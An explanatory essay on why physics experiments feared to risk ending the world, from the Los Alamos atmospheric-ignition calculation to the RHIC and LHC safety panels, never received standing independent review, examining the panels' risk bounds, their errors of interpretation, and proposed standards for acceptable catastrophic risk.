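# Why no independent review of experiments that might end the world was ever set up

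## What would independent review have meant, and what was done instead?

Several times since the 1940s, physicists have asked whether one of their own experiments could destroy the Earth. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Later physicists asked about particle accelerators, which drive protons or atomic nuclei close to the speed of light and smash them together. Most of the worry was about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, which first ran in 2008. Each time, a small group of physicists studied the question and concluded that the experiment was safe. Hardly any physicists think they were wrong.

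In every case the people running the experiment, or their close colleagues, chose the reviewers and received the result. From 2000 onwards a handful of critics objected to this and asked for a review by outsiders, but no government or laboratory ever set up a standing body to provide one. There are at least five possible explanations. Physicists may have resisted outsiders because they thought only insiders were competent to judge. Perhaps no authority had the legal power to insist on outside review. The risk may have looked too small to justify a standing body, no organised group may have stood to gain from demanding one, or the laboratories may have feared setting a precedent. Any explanation has to fit what the laboratories did, which varied more than the critics sometimes suggest.

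### The four catastrophes

The oldest fear concerned nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and can release energy when its nuclei fuse. Physicists at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start fusion in the air, with each reaction heating the next layer until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry about the oceans.

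A second, stranger scenario involves empty space itself, which physicists treat as a medium with a structure. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues compare its possible states to the liquid and solid phases of water. If empty space is not already in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough disturbance might tip a tiny region into that state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy far more than the Earth.

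Another concern is that a collider could make a microscopic black hole. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, no collider comes close to doing so. Kapusta (2008) notes in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that two colliding gold nuclei would have to squeeze all their energy into a radius of 10⁻³⁴ femtometres, while a single gold nucleus has a radius of 7 femtometres. But in some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes much stronger at tiny distances, and the LHC might be just powerful enough to make a black hole. Physicists expect that such a hole would evaporate at once by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, though nobody has observed this process directly. To be dangerous, a hole would have to form and then fail to evaporate, and both would be surprising. It could then settle inside the Earth and consume it.

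The strangelet got the most attention at Brookhaven. The nuclei of ordinary atoms consist of two kinds of quark, "up" and "down". A strangelet would be a lump that also contains "strange" quarks in nearly equal number, and theory cannot settle whether it would be stable. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) described how one could consume the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons like any nucleus and do no harm. A negatively charged one would attract the nearest nucleus, absorb it and shed the surplus positive charge, after which it may be negative again and able to absorb another. At about 0.3 nanograms it would be heavy enough to fall through rock to the centre of the planet. Above 1.5 nanograms, gravity and heat could keep it growing whatever its charge. The Earth would end up as a ball with roughly its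 present mass and a radius of about a hundred metres. According to Jaffe and colleagues, this could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it lasted long enough to have an effect, a collision could make one, and that lump were negatively charged. They thought each of these unlikely.

Physicists used the same argument against all three collider scenarios. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without visible disaster. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that roughly 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us; RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. This comparison is close to conclusive for vacuum decay. For strangelets and black holes, it depends on whether natural collisions resemble those in a collider, and much of the later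 argument was about how fast the products move. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products fly onward at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet would probably break up on the way. In a collider, two equal beams meet head-on and may leave the product almost at rest.

### What the critics wanted

Four people asked for something better than the reviews they had seen, and they did not ask for the same thing.

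In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, wanted society to agree beforehand on acceptable limits for catastrophic risk. He also wanted serious research, well before any experiment, on whether it could meet those limits, and wanted experts with no stake to take part in the debate. CERN funded some of his work on the paper. In *Law and the end of the world*, Cartlidge (2010) reported that Kent still preferred assessment by independent experts before construction to ad hoc panels that laboratories set up in response to media interest.

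Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome and a former secretary general of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, wanted two teams to assess the risk. *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (Calogero 2001) describes a blue team that tries to be objective and a red team that genuinely tries to prove the experiment dangerous, with the two then debating their findings. He thought this was more or less the practice for nuclear power stations, where those planning the plant usually organise the blue team and those who authorise it organise the red. He also wanted the work done before a laboratory had spent so much money that cancelling would be painful. But his "clear preference" was for CERN itself to make the final decision about a CERN experiment.

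Rees, the astrophysicist who had counted cosmic rays with Hut, wanted the public to have a larger role. He argued in *Our Final Century* (2003) that no experiment that could conceivably end the world should go ahead until the public, or a group representing it, was satisfied that the risk was below a level it could accept.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, went furthest. As Kapusta quotes him, he proposed in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that Congress consider a law under which a federal board would review every project in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology and forbid those posing an undue risk to human survival. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* (2020) instead says he proposed a permanent advisory body to inform public debate, a much milder measure that would have met quite different resistance.

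From these proposals one can put together four tests for a review that deserves to be called independent:

1. It takes place before the experiment does.
2. The reviewers have no stake in the experiment.
3. The laboratory can neither decline the review nor pick the reviewers.
4. The findings reach someone who is able to delay or stop the work.

Kent and Calogero care most about timing and stakes. Only Posner's proposed law would have secured the third point, that review be required and not left to a director's choice. A director who appoints a panel under pressure from the press may appoint a very good one, but the next director may not appoint one at all.

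### What the laboratories did

The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote the analysis of atmospheric ignition at Los Alamos. They belonged to the laboratory whose weapon they were assessing, the work was secret, and its readers were people inside the same project. According to Kent's summary, they found it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and thought it even less likely that a reaction would consume the whole atmosphere. They considered steam rising from the oceans less dangerous still. They did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction could travel in some more complicated way, and they called further work highly desirable. The surviving report is dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, although physicists had worked on the problem before that test. The public could read the report until the Los Alamos library closed access on the orders of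 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which Kent attributed to security fears after September 2001.

The number usually quoted with this calculation comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in March 1959. She had spoken to Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who had directed the bomb project's plutonium research in Chicago. Compton reportedly told her that he had decided against going ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculation had come out slightly lower. Kent could not see where this figure came from, because Konopinski and his co-authors gave no probability. In April 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried, that he regarded the analysis as definitive. He thought it allowed no meaningful statement about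 probabilities, since nothing plausible could bring about the conditions for ignition. He suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said it was "far, far too large".

Bethe's reply refutes the figure of three in a million, but it doesn't settle whether Compton would have accepted such a risk. Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that she reported him accurately and that he considered three in a million about the highest acceptable risk. If so, a senior official of the project had decided by himself what chance of ending the world was tolerable. Readers of the magazine learned of this fourteen years after the war, and no controversy followed.

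In the 1970s physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were colliding nuclei in a machine called the Bevalac, and a few of them wondered whether it could create a dense form of matter that would grow by absorbing its surroundings. Bernard Harvey, the associate director in charge of nuclear science, recruited a committee in January 1978 and sat on it himself. After a day and a half the members agreed unanimously that the machine would not create such matter and needed no special precautions. By then, experiments with lighter nuclei had been running for about three years. When Kapusta, a nuclear physicist who had been a student at Berkeley at the time, later asked the director's office for the one-page report, the staff searched and found no record of it. He got his copy from a colleague.

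Brookhaven's review of its RHIC collider began with letters to *Scientific American*. In March 1999 the magazine ran an article about the physics RHIC would explore, and in July it printed two worried replies. Michael Cogill of British Columbia asked what would happen if physicists changed "the underlying nature of things" and could not change it back. Walter Wagner had worked out that the collider lacked the energy to make a mini black hole, and he asked whether that was certain. Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, answered both. He called the black hole scenario "incredible". He said RHIC might, as "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", produce strangelets, but that no doomsday was plausible there either. He compared strangelets to "ice-9", a substance in a novel that freezes an ocean on contact, and Dar and colleagues suspected that this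 comparison set off the alarm. On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* carried the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The same article reported that Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a committee.

Marburger chose Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. They knew the subject as well as almost anyone. Jaffe had helped to develop the theory of strange matter in the 1980s, and Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator. They were also closely tied to the work under review. Busza led one of the experiments about to run on RHIC, and the panel's research drew on money from the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns Brookhaven. Posner objected that the members had strong reasons to want the experiments to happen. Kapusta replies that, as far as he knew, the two experimentalists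 had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together before. He adds that physicists enjoy demolishing each other's arguments. This is a fair reply to a charge of collusion, but it doesn't address the objection that all four wanted the same outcome.

The panel reported to Marburger in October 1999, when the collider had been built and its first beams already injected. Calogero commented, "Perhaps a bit late in the game!" *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (*Physics Today*, 2000) reported that the members found the catastrophe scenarios "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". In May 2000, after Kent had pointed out mistakes in how they described the risk, they issued a revised version that relied mainly on theory and again saw no reason to delay. Kent understood that the US government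 had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again on the basis of the second.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz published their own assessment of RHIC the same autumn. They had no connection with Marburger's panel and found a flaw in its argument from the survival of the Moon, so in that respect they acted as a red team. But all three were attached to CERN's Theory Division, and CERN was preparing its own heavy-ion experiment.

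CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, then set up a study group on the LHC, hoping, in Cartlidge's account, to head off a reaction like the one Brookhaven had faced. Calogero's text, in circulation by March 2001, already mentions a committee that Maiani had appointed, so Cartlidge seems to be wrong in placing the group after a 2002 paper by the string theorist Steven Giddings. That paper suggested that extra dimensions might allow the LHC to produce black holes, which gave the group a possibility to address. All but one of its members came from outside CERN. They reported to CERN's management in 2003 that the collider might indeed produce black holes, that these would evaporate before doing damage, and that nothing else about the machine posed a conceivable threat.

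Some physicists still doubted that the black holes would evaporate, and journalists and members of the public kept asking whether the collider was safe. In 2007 CERN's management commissioned a second group, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), made up of John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the American lawyer Eric Johnson, who has argued that courts should be willing to hear such cases, counts all five as members of CERN's Theory Division. *Review of the safety of LHC collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) lists Tkachev under the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Johnson notes that a September 2008 revision dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation. By either account, most or all of the people reviewing the safety of CERN's collider worked at CERN.

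For their case on black holes, Ellis and colleagues relied on a long paper by Giddings and Mangano, so Mangano, a member of the group, was relying on his own work. A fast-moving black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a slower one from the LHC could stay. The paper addressed this difference by pointing to certain white dwarf stars that are dense enough to stop the fast ones. Those stars still exist, so either such holes do not form or they do no harm. Ellis and colleagues repeated the 2003 verdict that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC" and thought that later work had strengthened it.

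In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson emphasizes how this argument changed. For RHIC, physicists said that the collider was too weak to make a black hole. In 2003 they said that any black hole would evaporate, and in 2008 that even a lasting one would be harmless. Some of the change came from the move to a more powerful machine. The rest came from physicists answering objections as they came up, as a red team would have wanted, although which objections came up was left to chance.

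After LSAG's report went to CERN's management, the President of the CERN Council, the body in which the member states govern the laboratory, asked the Scientific Policy Committee to examine it together with the paper by Giddings and Mangano. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five members of the panel that examined them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, and describes the task as giving the Council "an independent opinion". The full committee endorsed LSAG's conclusions.

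| Review | Before the experiment? | Reviewers without a stake? | Beyond the laboratory's power to decline? | A reader able to delay the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos calculation, 1940s | The calculation, yes; the surviving report, no | No, staff of the bomb project | No | Yes, the project's own leaders |
| Brookhaven panel, 1999 | Yes, but with the collider built | No, one member led a RHIC experiment | No, the director's choice | Yes, the director |
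| CERN study group, 2003 | Yes, five years ahead | Partly, all but one from outside CERN | No, the director-general's choice | Yes, CERN's management |
| LSAG and Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | Yes, by a few months | LSAG, no; the committee, partly | LSAG, no; the committee acted for the Council | Yes, the CERN Council |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because in the first three rows the person who could delay the work was also in charge of getting it done. The 2008 committee comes closest to what the critics wanted, since it already existed, its members did not work for CERN, and it answered to governments that could have kept the machine switched off. But the Council is CERN's own governing body, and nobody outside it could have demanded the opinion if its President had not asked for it.

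CERN calls its reviewers independent, which is a legitimate use of the word. *Safety of the LHC* describes the 2003 group as "a group of independent scientists" and the Scientific Policy Committee as "external scientists". James Gillies, CERN's head of communications, defended the process to Cartlidge in 2010 on similar grounds, saying that the committee consists of people from outside CERN, that the member states' representatives must endorse everything the laboratory does, and that LSAG's study went through peer review. Johnson acknowledges that nobody at CERN presented LSAG itself as independent. CERN uses "independent" to mean that the reviewers are not CERN employees and that other physicists have checked the work.

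To the critics, an independent reviewer was one with no stake in the answer. Working outside CERN didn't guarantee that, because CERN's experiments belong largely to scientists employed elsewhere. Kapusta, for example, worked at the University of Minnesota and would have counted as external, but he had just joined one of the LHC's experimental collaborations. Calogero recognized that the experts who know most are often the ones keenest to see the results, and he had no full solution to this problem.

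Ellis, an insider, told Cartlidge that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", but that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments held. Kent had used the phrase "foregone conclusion" years earlier, when warning against treating every risk analysis as a way to justify an experiment already decided on.

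## Were physicists right that only they could judge the risk?

The usual defence of leaving these reviews to physicists is that hardly anyone else can do the calculations. Whether a lump of strange matter would hold together depends on how hundreds of quarks interact, and even specialists can only approximate the answer. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, Calogero (2001) describes raising the subject with colleagues in particle physics, some of whom tended to think that outsiders should leave the matter to them, or joked about it. They would not accept that attitude in molecular biology because, they told him, the dangers of manipulating genes were real and somebody had to keep watch.

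Critics without the training did make elementary mistakes, and Jaffe and colleagues, the panel that Brookhaven's director appointed, corrected two of them. One was to worry about the total energy of a collision, when the danger depends on how tightly the energy is packed. If total energy were the measure, the panel wrote, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any collider experiment. The other mistake came from Walter Wagner, one of the letter-writers who had started the alarm. He thought that even a positively charged strangelet would fuse with the light atoms around it and keep growing. But positive charges repel, which is why the hydrogen in a glass of water doesn't fuse, and the same repulsion would keep a positive strangelet from fusing with nearby atoms. The panel worked out how often a large strangelet of charge six would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature. The average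 wait, in seconds, is a number with about 200,000 digits, whereas the age of the universe in seconds has 18.

Calogero agreed that only experts can assess such risks reliably. But he wanted experts on extremely unlikely, catastrophic accidents as well as experts on nuclei. Brookhaven's panel consisted entirely of physicists.

"Only physicists can judge the risk" contains two claims: that only physicists can work out what a collision might do, and that they should decide what chance of losing the Earth is acceptable. Working out what might happen requires knowledge of quarks, but that knowledge gives physicists no special authority to decide what risk is acceptable. The two 1999 reports on RHIC can be used to test both claims, because each contains a calculation and a statement of what the result meant for the public.

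### The "comfortable margin"

Both reports used astronomical evidence to set a risk bound, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe that the evidence allows. A bound isn't an estimate of the true risk, which could be lower. If someone draws a ball from a bag a hundred times, putting it back each time, and never draws a black one, black balls probably make up no more than a few per cent of the bag, and there may be none. Kent stressed that everything in both reports was consistent with a true risk of zero.

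The Brookhaven panel considered a risk at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in its ten-year life. With 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned, that is a chance of 5 × 10⁻¹² per collision. The panel then applied the same rate to natural collisions on the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have been hitting iron in the soil for about five billion years. At RHIC's energy, those collisions would have produced about 10¹¹ dangerous strangelets. Most would have broken up while slowing down, and the panel assumed that only one in ten million survived. That leaves 10,000, any one of which could have consumed the Moon. A similar calculation for gold nuclei at a lower energy leaves 50,000. Since the Moon still exists, the panel wrote that this "still leaves a comfortable margin of error".

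This argument rules out only a collider that is almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, which nobody had feared. Suppose RHIC's chance of making one were 1 in 10,000. The natural rate would then also be 10,000 times lower, and the Moon should have seen about one surviving strangelet in its whole history. The chance of it seeing none would be 1/e, or 37 per cent, so the Moon's survival doesn't rule out a 1 in 10,000 risk at RHIC. The panel never stated that figure. Kent derived it from the panel's numbers and wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public with it. Of the cases the panel calculated for the Moon, the closest to the experiment was gold nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's full energy. For that case, the same method gives an expected tenth of a strangelet, so the Moon's survival provides almost no reassurance.

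In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed at how such able people had gone wrong. If RHIC were sure to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon's chance of having survived would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is so small that it seems no change in the assumptions could make it matter. But the exponent is proportional to the risk, so if the risk were 10,000 times smaller, the Moon's chance of having survived would be about e⁻¹, or 37%.

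After Kent's criticism, the panel removed the phrase. In the May 2000 version, it also allowed for strangelets that would break up at RHIC itself, which lowered the figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and said it was not trying to decide what upper limit was acceptable. Calogero noticed that the panel had also removed the original report's closing sentence, which claimed to demonstrate that cosmic-ray collisions gave "ample reassurance".

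Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, contrasts the original figure with the standard that private companies face. American agencies that regulate pollution and medicines often step in when the chance of killing a single person is one in a million.

### Five hundred million safe years

Dar and two colleagues at CERN looked for natural collisions that resembled RHIC's more closely. When two cosmic rays collide head-on in space, they could produce a strangelet almost at rest, as a collider could. The strangelet would stay in the thin gas between the stars until a new star formed from that gas, and would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae in a thousand years, and they judged that astronomers could not have overlooked a new kind half as common. They calculated from this that each RHIC collision had less than a 10⁻¹⁹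 chance of making a slow strangelet. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so its yearly risk was below 1 in 500 million.

They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". This doesn't follow. A house with a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year has a 63 per cent chance of flooding at least once in a century. Likewise, a collider that ran for 500 million years with a yearly risk of 1 in 500 million would more likely than not destroy the Earth. The bound shows only that it would be unlikely to do so early on.

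Kent told the trio about the mistake in January 2000, a few weeks after the journal published their paper. Calogero criticized the sentence more gently. He thought its wording made little difference in practice, but that it would have been more correct, and less reassuring, to say that the time scale for a catastrophe was at least of the order of a hundred million years.

The trio put the risk over RHIC's planned ten-year run at no more than 1 in 50 million, which does follow from their assumptions. The Brookhaven panel's original report misdescribed this result as a factor of 10⁸ below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". Kent pointed out that a collider with a risk 10⁸ times higher could very well destroy the Earth within five years. The panel had treated any risk short of near-certainty as safe, as it had with the Moon.

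An eminent colleague made another error in conversation with Calogero, proposing to multiply the small probability derived from theory by the small probability derived from cosmic rays to get a far smaller one. Calogero answered with the example of a box that holds one black ball and one white ball. Theory and a record of past draws both give a one-half chance of drawing the black ball, but the chance is still one half, not a quarter. The colleague had still not conceded the point when Calogero wrote his paper.

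A statistician or an insurance actuary with no knowledge of particle physics could have caught all of these mistakes. Calogero worried that most citizens couldn't follow an argument about very small probabilities. He may have been right, but the physicists had trouble with such arguments too.

### Careful calculations, careless reassurance

Both groups did their calculations carefully and leaned towards caution. The trio assumed that only the heaviest nuclei could make strangelets, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at the speeds most dangerous to the Earth, and they said that these choices overestimated the danger. They also reported that their argument worked much less well for their own laboratory's planned heavy-ion experiment, where the safety margin was about 50,000 times lower, and they advised further work on it, so they were evidently not trying to hide the risk. The mistakes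 were in the explanations of what the numbers meant, and every one made the experiment sound safer than the calculation had shown.

If Posner was right that the Brookhaven panel's stake in RHIC mattered, we would expect this pattern of errors. A competent physicist with a stake in an experiment is unlikely to falsify a calculation, because colleagues will check it. He is more likely to let a comforting sentence through without checking it carefully. The errors don't prove that this happened, because physicists who only wanted to calm a frightened public would have made the same ones.

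Calogero thought that the experts had acted in good faith but, in their wish to calm the public, had been too conscious of public relations, "perhaps at the expense of candour if not objectivity". Many of the colleagues he spoke to seemed to care more about how a statement would sound than about whether it was complete. He was also unhappy with *Nature*, which had declined the trio's paper on the grounds that the topic was not of general enough interest. It then ran a commentary on the topic by the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow and the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, a week before the paper came out elsewhere. Calogero complained that the commentary repeated the argument from the Moon without mentioning the flaw that the trio had found in it. He thought that scientists would eventually lose the public's trust by smoothing over problems in this way, and would deserve to.

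Kent (2000) points out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that physicists learn to dismiss unlikely ideas, a further explanation that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. In ordinary research, pursuing a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right is usually a waste of time. Nobody takes seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses at once, because research would be very slow if they did. But when the question is whether an experiment could end the world, a 1 per cent chance that the safety argument is wrong is enormous, and so is a one-in-a-million chance. If Kent is right, physicists' experience in choosing which theories to work on makes them worse at judging which dangers to ignore.

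The panel replied that any limit fails if a determined pessimist may keep adding assumptions, however bad the physics. In the trio's example, strange matter grows inside stars but stops at about the mass of the Earth, so the stars keep shining and astronomers notice nothing. This would require the constants of the theory to take values precise to about one part in 10⁴⁹. Only a physicist can tell that this idea is absurd while another, which sounds just as odd to a layman, is merely improbable. So the reviewers do need to include physicists, but they also need somebody who will ask how improbable the second idea is.

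### What the physicists could reply

The best reply to Kent is that the safety case never depended on these bounds. In the original Brookhaven report, the panel had already concluded that theory alone was enough to exclude a dangerous strangelet, and it offered the evidence from the Moon and stars as additional support. Strangelets, if they exist, are cold and loosely bound, so they are unlikely to form in a heavy-ion collision, which is extremely hot. Small clumps of matter do sometimes form, and experimenters at an older Brookhaven accelerator had measured how fast the yield drops as the clumps get bigger. Each additional proton or neutron cuts it by a factor of about 50, and the panel allowed a further factor of 5 for each strange quark. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons, with 16 strange quarks, would therefore form in about one in 10⁴³ collisions. RHIC would produce 2 ×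 10¹¹ collisions. That strangelet would be positively charged and harmless, and a negatively charged one would be rarer because it needs even more strange quarks. The panel also expected the yield to be lower still at RHIC's higher energy.

This is a powerful argument, and neither Kent nor Calogero claimed that the experiment was dangerous. The panel said that a catastrophe would require several independent theoretical arguments to fail together, which would make it far less likely than the failure of any one. Calogero doubted that the arguments were independent. Whether strangelets are stable and what charge they carry both depend on how hundreds of quarks behave together, and he suspected that the chance of making one does too. If physicists were wrong about that behaviour, several arguments could fail at once. He trusted the experts' verdict but was a little disturbed that they had made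 so little effort to quantify the risk.

Glashow and Wilson thought RHIC was safe, but they did not think theory alone was enough to show it. They went through the reasons why a dangerous strangelet was unlikely and then wrote, as Calogero quotes them, that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, was not enough "to assuage our fears of this total disaster". The evidence from cosmic rays reassured them. They were glad that "someone has bothered to calculate" the risks, and evidently thought the question was fair. The later revision, however, weakened the cosmic-ray evidence.

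In its defence, the panel also corrected its text, and Kent called the revision an adequate response from a purely scientific point of view. He objected to what happened outside the journals. In April 2003, almost three years after the revision, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version, which included the phrase "comfortable margin". Johnson reports that by 2016 the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

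The physicists had a weaker reply on the question of what risk is acceptable. One can see a risk assessment as a piece of science, complete when the calculation is correct, or as a decision on behalf of everyone exposed to the risk, which needs a standard that the experimenters didn't choose. Johnson takes the second view. He says American law lets agencies decide for themselves whether their own experiments are safe enough, and he expects them to judge this badly when the harm is vast and the probability tiny. He thinks generalist judges may do better. Calogero would not have liked this, since he wanted scientists to have the main influence and feared "demagogues or charlatans or, at best, incompetent generalists". In its revised report, the panel declined to say what risk was acceptable but saw no reason to delay the collider. Those positions are consistent only if the risk is so close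 to zero that any sensible standard would permit it, as the panel believed it was.

### Who found the mistakes

The two groups were good at finding physical weaknesses in each other's work. The trio found that slow strangelets left a loophole in the argument from the Moon. The revised Brookhaven report then set out a weakness in the trio's argument from supernovae. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, which is long enough to do damage on Earth, and still decay long before a star could form around it, leaving no trace in the sky. The panel thought the idea "highly contrived", but it conceded that anyone who accepted both loopholes had no fully satisfactory limit from observation alone. In a note, it thanked Kent for correspondence about short-lived strangelets, along with Wagner, whose theory of fusion it had just refuted.

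Kent then went through both reports as a devil's advocate and found more gaps. The trio had assumed that a strangelet would survive collisions with interstellar gas if it moved at less than a tenth of the speed of light. Their bound depends on the cube of that speed, so if the true limit were half as high, the bound would be eight times weaker. Kent also noticed that a strangelet that became harmless by absorbing hydrogen, the most common gas in space, might still be dangerous among the heavier atoms of the Earth. And he questioned both groups' claim that a positively charged strangelet posed no threat. In the Sun, gravity would overcome the repulsion that makes it safe on Earth, and a spacecraft that included reused parts from a particle detector could conceivably carry one there. He thought the danger small, but neither group had seriously considered it.

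Kent did not specialise in strange matter, and Calogero worked mainly on the mathematics of equations that describe waves and many-body systems, but both had enough training to follow the reports and see where the reassurance went beyond the evidence. CERN had supported some of Kent's work on risk, and Calogero was attached to Italy's national institute for nuclear physics, but neither had an experiment at RHIC that depended on the answer. The last correction came after a query from someone outside physics, a lawyer named Johnson. Kent's own paper had overstated the Brookhaven panel's weakest bound by a factor of two for more than a decade, and he corrected it in 2015.

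The record supports the physicists' claim that judging the risk took expertise, but not that they had to assess their own experiments. The best critics were physicists who did not depend on the result, and such people existed in 1999. However, Kent deliberately left alone the theoretical arguments on which the panel finally relied. Checking those properly would have taken someone who understood strange matter in depth and had no interest in RHIC's results, and there were probably few such people. Brookhaven did not appoint a red team of the kind Calogero proposed, which could have got around this shortage, because a physicist assigned to prove an experiment dangerous has a reason to look for faults even if he is eager to see the data.

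## Was the risk too small to need an institution?

Perhaps nobody set up a standing review because the chance of disaster was too low to justify one. A red team takes money and time, and a laboratory could reasonably decline to spend either on a very unlikely danger. This was a good reason only if the chance was below an acceptable level. Physicists put a lot of work into estimating the chance and very little into deciding what level would have been acceptable.

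### Counting collisions in nature

The risk bounds all start from a count of natural collisions. If N collisions like the collider's have happened in nature and none did visible damage, the chance of damage per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/N. Multiplying that by the number of collisions planned gives a bound on the risk from the machine.

The risk is easiest to calculate for vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. Jaffe and colleagues divided RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions by the 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei that had happened naturally, which gave an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, and a collision needs two gold nuclei, so the bound for gold is ten billion times weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

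Strangelets are harder, because many would break up before they came to rest. The argument from supernovae avoids this problem by counting only slow ones. Dar and colleagues calculated that if a single collision has a chance p of making a slow strangelet, the gas needed to form a star like the Sun would collect about 10¹⁶ × p of them over ten billion years. A galaxy has some 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Astronomers would have noticed a rate of 2.5 per thousand years, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to make them explode, the dying stars would still shine, and enough of them would outshine the rest of the galaxy. On the trio's most pessimistic assumptions about these slow deaths, the bound is a hundred times weaker.

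Kent multiplied each of these bounds by the number of people on Earth, then about 6 billion, to get the expected deaths, which neither group had done. The table shows the same calculation for RHIC's planned ten years, using the panel's revised figures for the Moon.

| Evidence | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| No vacuum decay in our part of the universe | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
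| Survival of the Moon, iron nuclei at a lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Rate of supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, gold nuclei at a lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The three Moon bounds differ by a factor of 500,000 only because they rest on different assumptions about which natural collisions are comparable to RHIC's.

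### Is it absurd to multiply?

A bound of 2 in 100 million is roughly an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, a risk that swimmers accept. But a collider would impose that risk on everyone at once. If fifty million Earths each ran RHIC at that risk, one would probably be lost with its 6 billion people, an average of 120 deaths per Earth.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN trio, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent quoted this as a warning against trusting the risk expertise of scientists whom institutions pick to defend their experiments.

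De Rújula had a point, because the figure of 120 is only an upper limit, and if the true risk is zero, multiplying it by 6 billion still gives zero. But the trio had presented the bound as sufficient reassurance without any help from theory. Kent argued that to judge whether a bound is enough by itself, one has to ask whether one would still go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

Expected deaths are a sensible measure for that question. Kent relied on two standard principles of risk analysis. The first is that people are normally averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers profit on average. The second is that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together these imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. Kent thought it clear that the government would never have authorised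 RHIC if a radiation leak had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, and I can't think of any government that would.

On this reasoning, a risk stops being negligible when the expected number of deaths approaches one. For 6 billion people, that is a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The supernova bound is more than a hundred times higher.

### How low is low enough?

Kent then looked for a standard already in use for other dangers. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of a nuclear waste site to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in 100,000, and to go on reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed five. The world's population was about a billion times that. A policy that allows a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing five people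 should therefore allow at most a billionth of that chance, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year, of killing everybody. The trio's bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, was two million times too high by this standard.

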